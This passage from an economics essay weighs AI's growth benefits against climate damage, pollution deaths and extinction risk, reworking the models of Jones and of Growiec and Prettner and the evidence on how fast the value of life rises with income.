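Here C_t is consumption per person in year t of the baseline, C*_t is consumption per person in the same year of the future under study, L_t is population and D_t is the discount weight on year t. If utility is logarithmic and the future under study differs from the baseline only in having 4% lower consumption per person in years that carry half the total weight, then φ is about 2%.

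Ye and colleagues first run the model with an optimal carbon tax to find how much a planner would invest in AI. They then run it again with that investment, but hold the temperature to the path it would follow without AI. They compare this second run with a world without AI to get the full gain from AI, and with a world in which AI does warm the climate to get the loss from that warming. They express both as percentages of consumption in the world without AI.

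| | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gain without extra warming | 7.6% | 87.2% |
| Loss from extra warming, current policy | 1.6% | 23.2% |
| Share of gain lost, current policy | 21% | 27% |
| Share of gain lost, 2°C limit | 11% | 3% |
| Share of gain lost, optimal carbon tax | 4% | 1% |

The shares under current policy depend heavily on how much damage a degree of warming does. With one other published damage function, the loss in the first future is 5% of the gain. With another, it is 106%, so AI leaves people worse off.

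Deaths affect these figures only slightly and indirectly. Health makes up about 18% of the climate damage in the model, or 0.55% of world output at 3°C of warming, and the calibration does not separate deaths from illness. The model subtracts this amount from output, as it would a lost harvest. Warming does not change the model's population, so it does not shorten anyone's life. Ye and colleagues also assume that AI could eventually halve the health damage by helping people adapt. A planner who preferred a higher VSL therefore could not simply reprice the deaths within the 21%.

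### When AI prevents deaths

Some deployments may lower the death rate. The added risk δ in the rule g > δ·v(c) is then negative, so the deployment can be worth having even if it slightly reduces consumption.

Driverless cars are the best-documented candidate for such a count. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports the company's own comparison with human drivers in the same areas. In that comparison, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries, which implies about 3 serious or fatal crashes instead of the 58 expected with human drivers.

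The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body for US car insurers, studied about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, although the overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the comparison overstates Waymo's advantage, because the average human-driven car is older and may lack automatic emergency braking. If they are right, new cars with human drivers could provide part of the same benefit. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that the data also come from places with almost no snow and leave out motorways. Robotaxis often drive empty between passengers. If they cover 1.5 miles for every mile a private car would have driven, 81% fewer injury crashes per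 mile becomes about 71% fewer per trip.

Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for us to compare fatal crashes alone. Ordinary driving in the US leads to a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three over the distance Waymo has driven. Even if the true average were three, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no deaths. The case that driverless cars save lives is strong, but it relies more on data about serious injuries than on data about deaths.

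If driverless cars halved the national death rate per mile, they would have to cover about 80 billion miles a year, or under 3% of American driving, to save 433 lives a year, the number of deaths data centres caused in 2023. Waymo is driving about 50 million miles a quarter. The lives saved also count towards a decision only if the decision affects how many are saved. For example, safer taxis don't count in favour of a data centre that serves chatbots unless the taxis depend on it.

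### What US agencies now count

In a January 2026 rule on combustion turbines, the kind of machine that powers Colossus 2, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on deaths from fine particles. The agency's reason, according to Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, is that earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". The agency says it still considers effects on health but will not put a dollar value on them until it trusts its models enough. The costs to industry do have a dollar estimate, about $22.6 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary cost of air pollution’s health impacts dropped from EPA assessments*.

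US federal agencies are now inconsistent in how they value deaths. The Department of Transportation's guidance values a road death at about $14 million, but the EPA's totals include no dollar value for deaths from power plant particles. The legal scholar Richard Revesz argues in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits without a dollar value are easier to ignore.

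The legal effect is smaller than the headlines suggested. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* explains that the requirement to compare costs and benefits comes from executive orders. The Clean Air Act itself requires the EPA to set standards without weighing industry's costs against a dollar value for health.

Uncertainty is a poor reason to leave the value blank. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, told Hirji that the agency could publish a range, as it has before. For a 2024 limit on fine particles, the EPA expected 4,500 fewer early deaths and up to $77 of benefits per dollar of cost, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Will Stop Considering Pollution’s Cost to Health* (2026). Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the rule's benefits would exceed its costs. The catalytic system on the turbines would cost more than it was worth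 if its benefits were half the estimate, and a published range would show how close that decision is.

### Why the price can be trusted here

Spread over the US population, 433 deaths a year amount to a risk of about 1.3 in a million per person. That is about one-thirtieth of the average workplace risk behind most estimates of the VSL. Even in the worst-hit county, the cost per household is about seven times the national average, so the VSL, which is a price for small risks, is the right one to use. COBRA's results are also close to linear in emissions, so an analyst can add the deaths from one plant to those from another.

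Millions of people breathe these particles every year, which gives epidemiologists enough deaths to study, and satellites can reveal within months that a new source is polluting more than expected. The largest remaining uncertainty is about a factor of two. Qiang and colleagues get 8.5 deaths a year instead of 4.4 when they use a more recent study of how particles affect death rates. An error of that size can change whether a turbine should have a catalytic system, but it can't reverse a comparison in which the gain is 30 times the cost.

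## How much extinction risk would faster growth justify?

Putting a price on small risks is enough to judge a data centre's pollution, but advanced AI might make everyone many times richer or kill everyone. Economists compare outcomes that large using growth models, which add up utility over the whole future. Jones works through two such models in *The A.I. Dilemma*, both of which assume that a world without advanced AI faces no risk of extinction.

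### A risk that comes with every year of use

In the first model, a planner chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a proportion g and carries a probability δ of extinction. After T years, consumption is c = c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is today's level, and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger happen at once, after which the survivors consume c for ever. The planner therefore chooses T to maximise

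e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT)).

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply this whole expression, so they do not affect the choice. One more year of use costs δ·u(c) in expected utility and adds g·c·u′(c). The planner should continue while the gain is larger and stop when the two are equal, which happens at

v(c) = g/δ.

The planner now applies the same marginal rule, g > δ·v(c), after every step. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and eventually another year of growth no longer justifies the risk.

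With growth (g) at 10% a year and extinction risk (δ) at 1% a year, the planner stops using AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. Today it is worth six. With log utility, v(c) = 6 + log c, so log c has to rise by 4, a 55-fold increase in consumption. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is 33%. For comparison, Jones notes that US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

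With γ at 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. The planner stops after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. With γ at 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance.

If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5. Jones sets today's value of a life-year at 6 in every version, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever γ is. The versions always give the same answer on whether to start and differ only on when to stop. The planner starts only if δ is below 1.67%. With log utility, the time the planner uses the AI changes very quickly near that threshold. At a δ of 1.5%, it is 7 years instead of 40.

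These stopping points maximize expected utility, but the planner would tolerate much more risk if the only alternative were no AI. With log utility, expected utility rises from 6 to 6.7 over the first 40 years and then declines slowly. Running the AI for 94 years, with a 61% chance of extinction, would still be slightly better than never using it. With γ at 2, the same is true of running it for 10 years, with a 9.5% chance of extinction.

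Jones also points out that people with different incomes would disagree. With δ at 2% and log utility, anyone who consumes less than 37% of the US average would want to turn the AI on, because a year of their life is worth less than five years of their consumption. With γ at 2, the threshold rises to 86%. People cannot make this choice individually, because extinction would kill everyone.

### A single gamble

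The second model replaces the yearly risk with a single one. At the moment of adoption, everyone dies with probability δ. If they survive, consumption grows at 10% a year for ever instead of 2%. Let U be the total discounted utility of a future without extinction. Adopting the AI raises expected welfare if

(1 − δ)·U(with AI) > U(without AI),

so the risk cut-off is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

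Jones discounts future utility at a total of 2% a year. Half of this reflects an ordinary death rate of 1% a year, and the other half is impatience, net of births. Write r for this total rate, and set today's consumption and population to 1. For γ above 1, the sum over the whole future is then

U(g) = ū/r − 1 / ((γ−1)·(r + (γ−1)·g)).

The first term is what people would get if they were at the ceiling ū from the start. The second is what they lose because they have not reached it yet, and faster growth shrinks this loss.

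Take γ at 2, which makes ū equal to 7. Without AI, U is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. With AI, it is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7. The cut-off is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Multiplying each total by r turns it into an average utility per year, which is easier to compare with today's utility of 6:

| γ | Ceiling | Average without AI | Average with 10% growth | Cut-off, 10% growth | Cut-off, infinite consumption |
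|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 7.0 | 10.8 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 7 | 6.50 | 6.83 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.33 | 6.45 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Jones uses a γ of 1.01 as a stand-in for log utility. The last column is for what economists call a singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite at once. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption gives a utility of only 7 a year. Ordinary growth would already raise average utility to 6.5, and 10% growth would close two-thirds of the remaining gap. Infinite consumption would add only another 0.17 a year, so the cut-off rises no further than 7.1%.

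For a singularity with γ above 1, the cut-off is a product of two fractions:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)·v(c₀)) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)·g₀/r),

where g₀ is growth without AI. The first fraction is the share of the maximum possible utility that people do not yet have, which is one seventh when γ is 2. The second is the part of that shortfall that ordinary growth would leave unfilled, and it is one half. With true log utility there is no ceiling, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing.

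In the formula, a lower r means that the planner cares more about the distant future. If r falls from 2% to 0.55%, the cut-offs for a singularity fall from 7.1% to 3.1% and from 2.6% to 0.9%. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, and a more patient planner gives more weight to the years they would spend there, which extinction would destroy. With log utility and 10% growth, the same fall in r raises the cut-off from 36% to 60%, because the gap in utility between fast and slow growth keeps widening for ever.

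These figures come from the 2023 working paper. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) is the version published in *American Economic Review: Insights*. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a set of slides summarising that version, gives a tolerable risk of 33% for log utility and "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3. The second figure fits a γ of 3 but is too low for a γ of 2, where the inputs above give 4.9%.

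All of these cut-offs assume that AI leaves ordinary death rates unchanged. They are much higher if it also cures diseases.

### Why a similar model tolerates almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare the same two futures and reach far stricter limits. "p(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it. They argue that growth can explode only if AI takes over the main decisions in the economy, because slow human decision-making would otherwise limit it. After a takeover, output could grow about as fast as computing hardware, which they put at 20% to 30% a year. Without a takeover, they assume growth of 1.75% a year.

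If the AI's goals conflict with human survival, everyone dies at once. At a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, the planner would accept a 45% chance of this with log utility. With γ at 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner would accept only 0.28%. With γ at 2, it is about 0.001%, or 1 in 87,000. (One passage in the paper prints the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table gives it as the fraction 0.0028, and the paper's later discussion correctly has 0.28%.)

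At γ = 2, Jones's cut-off for 10% growth is more than 4,000 times higher. The difference in growth rates cannot explain this, since faster growth should make the planner accept more risk. The explanation is the point at which each model sets utility to zero. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption today. Growiec and Prettner use

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

where C is consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence. Utility is zero at C = 1, where a person can only just survive. There is no separate constant to adjust, so today's value of C alone determines how much a year of life is worth.

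Their results reveal the value they used. With log utility, the tolerated risk works out as

p = (0.30 − 0.0175) / (0.03·log C + 0.30).

Setting p to the reported 0.4536 gives log C = 10.76, so C is about 47,000. The reported risks for γ of 1.5 and 2 give the same value, which is close to a typical American's annual consumption in dollars. This suggests that Growiec and Prettner entered consumption in dollars, which would set subsistence at one dollar a year.

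With log utility, the choice does little harm, because a year of life is then worth 10.8 years' consumption. At higher values of γ it has an enormous effect:

| γ | Implied value of a life-year, in years of consumption | Tolerated risk as published | Tolerated risk if a life-year is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 432 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 46,999 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

For a person who consumes $47,000 a year and has 40 years left, these ratios imply a VSL of about $20 million, $800 million and $88 billion. The $20 million figure is within the range that US agencies use, while the $88 billion figure is more than 6,000 times the official central value. If subsistence were $2 a day instead of $1 a year, the tolerated risk at γ = 2 would be about 0.8%.

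Growiec and Prettner give a reason for valuing humanity's survival above the sum of individual lives. People may accept a risk to themselves more readily than humanity should accept a risk to everyone, because after ordinary deaths the survivors can still have children. That would justify a higher value of survival at every γ, but not a value 4,000 times higher at γ = 2 than at γ = 1. Their central claim, that a planner with a realistic γ would insist on almost complete safety, therefore depends on the unit in which consumption is measured. With the usual value of a life-year, the planner in the same model accepts a one-in-six chance of extinction at γ = 1.5.

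The last column of the table is close to Jones's results. At γ = 2, Jones's model gives 6.3% for 30% growth. The remaining difference comes from the discount rate and the slower growth without AI.

They also say that a more patient planner would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their results support this for log utility but not for higher γ. At γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% cuts the tolerated risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Jones's model has the same split between bounded and unbounded utility.

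Growiec and Prettner, unlike Jones, allow extinction to come later, for example because an AI that starts with good goals cannot correct them when circumstances change. Even if extinction were certain, the planner would accept the AI at γ = 1.5 as long as extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. With log utility, 42 years would be enough. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, these thresholds fall to 63 and 34 years. Such short periods are acceptable only because of discounting. At 3% a year, utility 63 years from now counts for 15% of its full value.

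The danger could also grow with the economy. When the yearly hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, the planner at γ = 1.5 rejects the AI unless consumption's effect on the hazard is almost exactly zero. When the hazard levels off, the planner accepts at most about 0.009% a year. Both results use the same inflated value of life, so they are too strict by the usual standard.

Estimates of the actual risk fall on both sides of these limits. The survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier had a median of 5% or 10%, which is at or above Jones's cut-off of 4.9% for a γ of 2. Growiec and Prettner also list an estimate of 0.38% from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. That is below every cut-off in Jones's model for 10% growth, but above the published limit of 0.28% for a γ of 1.5.

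### Is 10% growth plausible?

Jones chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and some people in the industry expect more. Moll and Imas (2026) collect several such predictions in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* mentions 30% or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for an economy that doubles in the 2030s, perhaps more than once, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year.

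Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They suggest thinking first about how rich people will be. Over 15 years, growth of 4.7% a year doubles income, which would already be remarkable, while 10% quadruples it and 16.6% multiplies it by ten. Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

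They expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively. Standard growth theory also allows double-digit growth, because machines that replace workers remove the limit set by the supply of labour. But they doubt whether the other conditions for such growth would all be met at once. Businesses would have to automate tasks quickly across the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending on what the machines produce instead of on scarce land or human company. Firms would need customers and a reason to invest. AI would also have to speed up research without causing cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain.

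Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes a related obstacle called weak links. If production needs many different tasks, the slowest one limits total output. Desktop computers have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but their users are nowhere near that much more productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute. Jones still thinks it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate once machines can do nearly every task.

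According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), software is about 2% of the US economy, so making it free would raise output only modestly. In one of the article's illustrative calculations, AI takes over all cognitive work, which makes up half of all inputs to production, and GDP rises by only 19%. Jones wrote all these papers before joining Anthropic in mid-2026.

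Most forecasters expect even less growth than Moll and Imas do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. Although respondents expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, the median forecast in every group was annual US growth of 2.5%, compared with 1.7% to 2% in standard forecasts.

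Putting these possibilities into Jones's second model, with everything else unchanged, gives the following cut-offs:

| What AI does to consumption | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 30% a year | 63% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Grows 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Grows 4.5% a year | 15% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Grows 2.5% a year | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Rises once by 19%, then grows 2% a year | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

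When γ is 2 or 3, the growth forecast matters surprisingly little at the top of the table. The acceptable risk differs by about a factor of two between forecasts of 30% and 4.5% growth, compared with a factor of four under near-log utility. The choice of γ matters much less in the bottom row than it does for 10% growth, because AI's advantage in the bottom row stays at 19% forever. With 10% growth, the advantage widens every year, and near-log utility values the very large later gains far more than a γ of 2 or 3 does.

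The table's cut-offs assume that faster growth starts as soon as people take the risk, which favors AI. Weak links could delay the growth by many years. Jones argues that they could also bring the danger forward, because damage to one critical part can bring down a whole system. An AI that is superhuman at writing software but cannot yet run a factory could still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If the risk comes now and 10% growth starts 15 years later, the cut-offs fall from 35% to 28% for near-log utility, from 4.9% to 2.7% for a γ of 2, and from 1.9% to 0.8% for a γ of 3.

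### Waiting, or growing out of danger

In Jones's second model, the only choices are to adopt the AI now or never. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Under the model's other assumptions, with γ at 2 and a current risk of 3%, which is below the cut-off, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.14 percentage points. With log utility, the delay must lower it by about 0.7 points, because the lost growth is worth more. So even a planner who would accept today's risk should usually be willing to wait for modest progress on safety.

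In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model to include a pause of this kind. The original table of best pauses contained an error, and Houlden released corrected code in August 2025. In the corrected results, some pause is better than none for certain parameter values.

There is also an argument for going faster. Jones assumes that a world without AI is safe, but nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already exist. Aschenbrenner, in a 2020 paper, and later Philip Trammell studied economies in which growth creates danger but also pays for protection. In their early version, as Growiec and Prettner describe it, the yearly probability of extinction is

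m = m̃ · C^ε · H^(−β),

where C is consumption, H is the amount of "safety goods" people have accumulated, and m̃, ε and β are positive constants. At first, people are poor and spend almost everything on themselves, so the danger rises with consumption. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. They then spend more on safety, and the danger eventually falls. According to Jones, Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may now be living in a "time of perils", with technology advanced enough to be dangerous but too little wealth to spend enough on protection.

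Faster growth can shorten the period of danger. Suppose the extinction risk is 0.1% a year until the economy is eight times its present size. Reaching that size takes 104 years at 2% growth, for a total risk of 9.9%, but only 52 years at 4% growth, for a total risk of 5.1%.

In a 2025 model by Aschenbrenner and Trammell, society reduces the danger by withholding part of its output from consumption. Humanity avoids eventual extinction only if the share of output that people consume shrinks towards zero fast enough. Total consumption can still grow if output grows faster than the share shrinks. But competing countries or companies may not cooperate well enough to withhold that much output.

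The argument also applies only to dangers that depend on how long people spend at a given stage of development, such as an arsenal that somebody might use in any given year. If the danger comes from building each more powerful AI system, growing twice as fast means taking the same steps in half the time, and the total risk is no lower. It could be higher, because there is less time for safety research between steps. In Jones's first model, if doubling the speed doubles both g and δ, reaching 55 times today's consumption still carries a 33% risk.

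Some extra risk could still be justified if AI removed dangers that already exist. Growiec and Prettner cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at one in six, with AI responsible for about 10 percentage points. The other risks amount to a little under 0.1% a year. If they would otherwise last forever and a successful AI ended them at once, the cut-off in Jones's second model with γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to about 9%.

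Growiec and Prettner suggest a lower figure for the danger from other sources. A value near the top of their range, about 1 in 3,000 a year, would raise the cut-off only to 6.5%. They add that AI could also make these dangers worse, for example by designing deadly pathogens, and the cut-off would then be lower than 4.9%.

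## How much is extra output worth to people who are already rich?

With 10% growth, the planner in Jones's second model accepts a 35% risk of extinction if γ is 1.01, but only 4.9% if γ is 2. The parameter γ describes how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists can look for evidence about it in people's decisions about saving, work and safety, but these decisions imply different values of γ.

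### Why γ above 1 puts a ceiling on utility

With γ at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, utility is u(c) = 7 − 1/c. The first doubling of consumption adds 0.5 to utility, the second adds 0.25, and the third adds 0.125. All doublings from today onward add only 1 in total, so utility never rises above 7. In general, each doubling adds 2^(1−γ) times as much as the one before. If γ is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and the total is finite. With log utility (γ = 1), the ratio is 1, so every doubling adds 0.69 and utility has no upper limit.

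Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way. With γ at 2, someone who consumes eight times as much as people do today would gain 0.06 from another doubling but 6.9 from another year of life. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, use this contrast to explain why societies spend a growing share of their income on health. In their simplest model, a society divides its output between health care, h, and everything else, c. The best division satisfies

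h/c = η·v(c),

where η is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%. If η is 0.03 and a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the society should spend 15% of its output on health. If output then doubles and η stays the same, the best share rises to 25% with γ at 2, but only to 17% with log utility.

The share of US spending that goes to health rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. In Hall and Jones's full model, the optimal share depends on γ, which sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. The optimal share exceeds 30% by the middle of this century if γ is 2, but falls over time if γ is 1.01, because each increase in health care extends life by less than the last.

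Hall and Jones took their γ value of 2 from research on saving, asset prices and labour supply, rather than estimating it from health spending, and showed that it could account for the trend. But they acknowledge that among individual Americans, health spending rises much less than in proportion to income. They reply that insurance stops people from choosing how much to spend.

In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones modelled an economy in which some inventions kill people. He found that safety eventually takes priority over growth even with log utility, which has no ceiling. A ceiling on utility makes this happen sooner.

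### Checking γ against the value of life

The dollar value of a year of life is u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1%, the top of this fraction rises by c·u′(c)/u(c) per cent, which is 1/v, and the bottom falls by γ per cent. The value of a life-year therefore rises by

γ + 1/v

per cent. This is its income elasticity, the percentage change for each 1% change in income, if consumption rises in line with income. With v at 6, it is 1.17 for log utility and 2.17 for a γ of 2.

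The VSL has the same elasticity if people live equally long and the difference in income lasts for life. Researchers can therefore estimate γ by measuring how much people's willingness to pay for safety rises with income. Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, pointed out that estimates from labour and product markets put the elasticity at 0.5 to 0.6, which is too low to fit the values of γ that financial economists had found. Those values were above 1, often well above it, and imply an elasticity at least as high.

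Later estimates are somewhat higher. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* pools 276 studies from 49 countries, and most of its elasticity estimates are at or slightly above 1. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) uses surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety, and finds an elasticity of about 1 in poorer countries and 0.55 in affluent ones.

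Studies that follow one country over time tend to give higher figures. Costa and Kahn (2004), in *Changes in the Value of Life*, estimated the value of life in the United States at ten-year intervals from 1940 to 1980 and found an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7. Surveys in the Chinese city of Chengdu in 2005 and 2016 imply an elasticity of 3. But two Czech surveys five years apart give only about 0.8.

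Subtracting 1/6 from each elasticity gives the γ it implies. Putting that γ into Jones's second model shows how much is at stake:

| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Implied γ | Risk cut-off, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Masterman and Viscusi, affluent countries | 0.38 | any risk short of certainty |
| 1.0 | Typical OECD estimate | 0.83 | 80% |
| 1.6 | Costa and Kahn, middle of range | 1.43 | 12% |
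| 2.17 | What a γ of 2 requires | 2 | 4.9% |
| 3.0 | Chengdu surveys | 2.83 | 2.1% |

Comparisons across people and countries favour a γ below 1, while most comparisons over time favour a γ above 1. The larger collections of studies do not support a γ of 2, and a smaller v would put the implied γ even further below 2. Adhami, Bils, Jones and Klenow find that v has averaged nearly 3 across countries since 1960. With a v of 3, an elasticity of 1 implies a γ of 0.67.

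### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates from Taiwan depend heavily on the method used. Hammitt and colleagues found that the VSL there grew fivefold while household earnings grew by 60% and GDP per person grew about two and a half times. If rising income caused all of this increase, the income elasticity is between 2 and 5. But a worker's measured VSL depends partly on which job they chose, and those choices changed as the economy developed. Hammitt and colleagues therefore estimated a VSL for each worker, then examined how it varied with household income and personal characteristics. This method gave a lower elasticity, between 0.65 and 0.91.

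This correction weakens the case for a γ of 2, because Hall and Jones had cited an early version of the Taiwanese study, along with Costa and Kahn's work, as evidence that the value of life grows about twice as fast as income. Hammitt and colleagues think Costa and Kahn's estimate may have the same problem. When the OECD tried to isolate changes within countries over time, it estimated an elasticity of 1.6, but the confidence interval, from −1.5 to 4.8, is too wide to settle the question.

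Comparisons across people that use a single year's income tend to underestimate the elasticity, because that income is a poor guide to how much someone can spend over a lifetime. Evidence about rich people is also limited. The OECD's estimates for high-income countries alone ranged from −0.6 to 1.5.

The link between the elasticity and γ is also uncertain. The formula assumes that people cannot adjust how much they work when their circumstances change. According to Hammitt and colleagues, a 2010 paper by Evans and Smith showed that the elasticity can be lower than γ when people can make that adjustment. A low elasticity would then be compatible with the higher values of γ found in studies of saving and investment.

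A γ well below 1 is hard to accept. If γ were 0.38, doubling a person's consumption would lower the value of their next dollar by less than a quarter, so people would be much more willing to take financial risks than most are. The evidence on the value of life fits a γ close to 1 better than a γ of 2, but it doesn't rule out 2.

### New goods

All of these estimates treat utility as a fixed curve that people move along as they get richer. Trammell and Jones (2026) argue in *When GDP Misleads* that the curve shifts. One of their examples is Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously wealthy but died of an infection in 1836. He could not have bought antibiotics at any price, because nobody had discovered them.

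Suppose that each good has its own limit. Beyond a certain point, more food in a day adds almost nothing, and neither do more phones. Total utility is the sum over the goods that exist,

U = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_N(c_N),

and each term has a ceiling. With a fixed list of goods, U has a ceiling too. Every useful invention adds a term and raises it. The utility of people who already have all they want of the existing goods can therefore still grow, and a curve fitted to past consumption won't show by how much.

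GDP growth can fall when a new invention makes people better off. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows by 1% a year. People soon have plenty of food, so they spend a growing share of their income on music. GDP growth is the average of the two goods' growth rates, weighted by spending, so it falls towards 1%. People are better off than they would have been without quartets, yet GDP eventually ends up lower. Trammell thinks AI could similarly bring great prosperity without a great rise in GDP growth, or the reverse.

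Failing to measure quality is a different problem, and better price indices can correct for it. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes a study in which two MIT researchers used old Sears catalogues to track how products improved. They found that American consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with about 10-fold in the usual figures. Correcting this error also changes the estimates of γ. If measured consumption doubles while the VSL triples, the elasticity is about 1.6. If adjusting prices for quality shows that consumption actually rose fourfold and the VSL sixfold, the elasticity is about 1.3.

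New goods could also explain why elasticities tend to be higher over time than across people. People alive in the same year can buy the same goods, so comparing them shows the shape of the curve at that time. Over several decades, inventions may make life more valuable without making an extra dollar much less valuable. The VSL then rises faster than income growth alone would raise it, and researchers who attribute the whole rise to income will overestimate γ.

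### Inferring utility from the price of safety

Trammell and Jones propose a way to measure how much better off people have become without listing every good. The VSL is lifetime utility W divided by the marginal utility of a dollar, so

W = VSL × u′.

Nobody can observe u′, but interest rates reveal how fast it changes. A person who saves a dollar has 1 + i dollars next year, where i is the interest rate. People who can save a little more or less will adjust until a dollar saved is worth as much to them as a dollar spent today. If they discount next year's utility at a rate ρ, the marginal utility of a dollar must fall by about i − ρ a year. This gives

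growth of W = growth of VSL + ρ − i.

The formula needs no price index, because inflation raises the VSL's growth rate and the interest rate by the same amount. It also accounts for anything else that makes life better, such as cleaner air or more freedom.

Trammell and Jones combine Costa and Kahn's estimates with the Department of Transportation's current VSL and find that the VSL grew by 6.0% a year from 1940 to 2024. With ρ set at 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold in total. If they instead assume that the VSL rose in proportion to income, the increase is about fivefold. The conventional method, which applies a fixed utility function to consumption growth, gives roughly a doubling.

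Death has a utility of zero on this scale, so we can restate these multiples as risks. If utility has risen fivefold, a person would accept up to an 80% chance of immediate death for a life today instead of one in 1940. If it has only doubled, the limit is 50%. The 80% figure seems too high to take literally.

The estimate is also very sensitive to the interest rate. Trammell and Jones use the rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, plus one percentage point. They add the point because investors accept a low return on assets that are safe and easy to sell. Using the Treasury bill rate alone would turn the fivefold increase into a twelvefold one. At three points above that rate, lifetime utility has barely changed since 1940, and at four points above, it has fallen by more than half. Shares have returned far more than Treasury bills, although part of that return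 is compensation for risk. In March 2026, Trammell and Jones were still working out how to account for that risk, and noted that doing so could make the growth of utility negative.

The timing of the gains doesn't fit well with the explanation that they came from new goods. In the version based on Costa and Kahn, all of the increase came before 1980. Lifetime utility then fell by 0.5% a year, or about a fifth in total, during the decades when personal computers and smartphones spread. The fall may partly reflect a change of method, since Costa and Kahn studied young men and the Department of Transportation's figure applies to everyone.

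People may also have become more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to how good their lives are. Trammell and Jones give the example of losing belief in heaven (quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*). Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL*, an earlier version of the argument, adds that workers may have changed their minds about how dangerous certain jobs are. Trammell treats the result as slight evidence for each of several explanations, because the gap between the two methods seems too large for any one of them to explain.

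### What happens to the low cut-offs

The 4.9% cut-off for a γ of 2 is based on the assumption that utility can never rise above 7, whatever AI invents. If that limit can rise, the result depends on whether AI makes it rise faster.

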